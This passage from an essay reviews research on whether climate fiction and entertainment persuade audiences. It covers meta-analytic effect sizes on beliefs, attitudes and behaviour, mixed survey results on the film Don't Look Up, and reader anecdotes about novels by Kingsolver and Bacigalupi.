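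In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson suggests that these results are a lower limit, because novels are longer than short stories and people meet the same message in many places. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. He also surveyed 161 readers of climate novels and found that they tended to be younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than people who don't read them, so few of the people who might be persuaded by these novels will read one.

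The evidence on film, television and radio is broader. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, combined 77 experiments involving 24,380 people. On average, a story moved its audience 0.236 standard deviations towards its message, compared with no message or an unrelated one. That would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 59th percentile.

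| What researchers measured | Average effect, in standard deviations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| How important the issue seems | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| What people think others do | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |

The near-zero effect on what people think others do is discouraging for anyone who hopes fiction will solve coordination failures. To help in an assurance game, a story would have to change what people expect of one another. But only eight studies measured any kind of social norm, so a moderate effect is still possible.

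The effect averaged 0.268 immediately afterwards and 0.199 when researchers waited more than a day to measure it. It looks more durable than the climate stories' effect, but the two averages come from different studies, and almost all the studies that followed the same people over time found that the effect shrank. Effects were about three times as large in laboratories (0.322) as in the field (0.112), where researchers have less control over whether people pay attention.

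Stories may not persuade people better than plain information does. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in 14 direct comparisons. The 2024 experiment, with 1,085 British adults, compared a text adapted from a United Nations climate report with a story about someone who acts to protect the environment. The factual text produced more support for climate policies, which matters most when a danger calls for a common rule. An animated version of the story increased donations to environmental charities most. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, also pooled earlier studies and found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on how communicators presented them.

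Two surveys about *Don't Look Up* got different results for Republicans. In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, which draws on more than 2,700 survey responses, Marshall and Lu report that watching the film made Democrats 1 percent more supportive of immediate government action on the climate and independents 9 percent more, but made Republicans 15 percent less supportive. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, surveyed 2,045 people in spring 2022 and found stronger pro-environmental attitudes among viewers who were deeply absorbed in the film, including Republicans. Both results could be true if many Republicans disliked the film and only a few became absorbed in it. But people usually choose what they watch, and those who already worry about the climate may be more easily absorbed, so surveys like these are weak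 evidence of the film's effect.

Readers who do become concerned may not know what would help. A teacher in Texas told Schneider-Mayerson that Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* had made her rethink her priorities, and that she had started using recyclable shopping bags. Shopping bags make almost no difference to the climate. Models are better than novels at showing what would help, so it might be worth testing a story together with a short explanation of the game its characters are in.

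Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife* is set in a future American Southwest where states close their borders to people fleeing drought. Bacigalupi wanted readers to sympathise with the migrants, and the book led some of them to do so, but it frightened others. One, a cashier in Pennsylvania who called himself very liberal, thought about what people without water might do to him for an hour of access to his water. He had learned from the book to expect the worst of other people, and in an assurance game that is reason enough not to cooperate.
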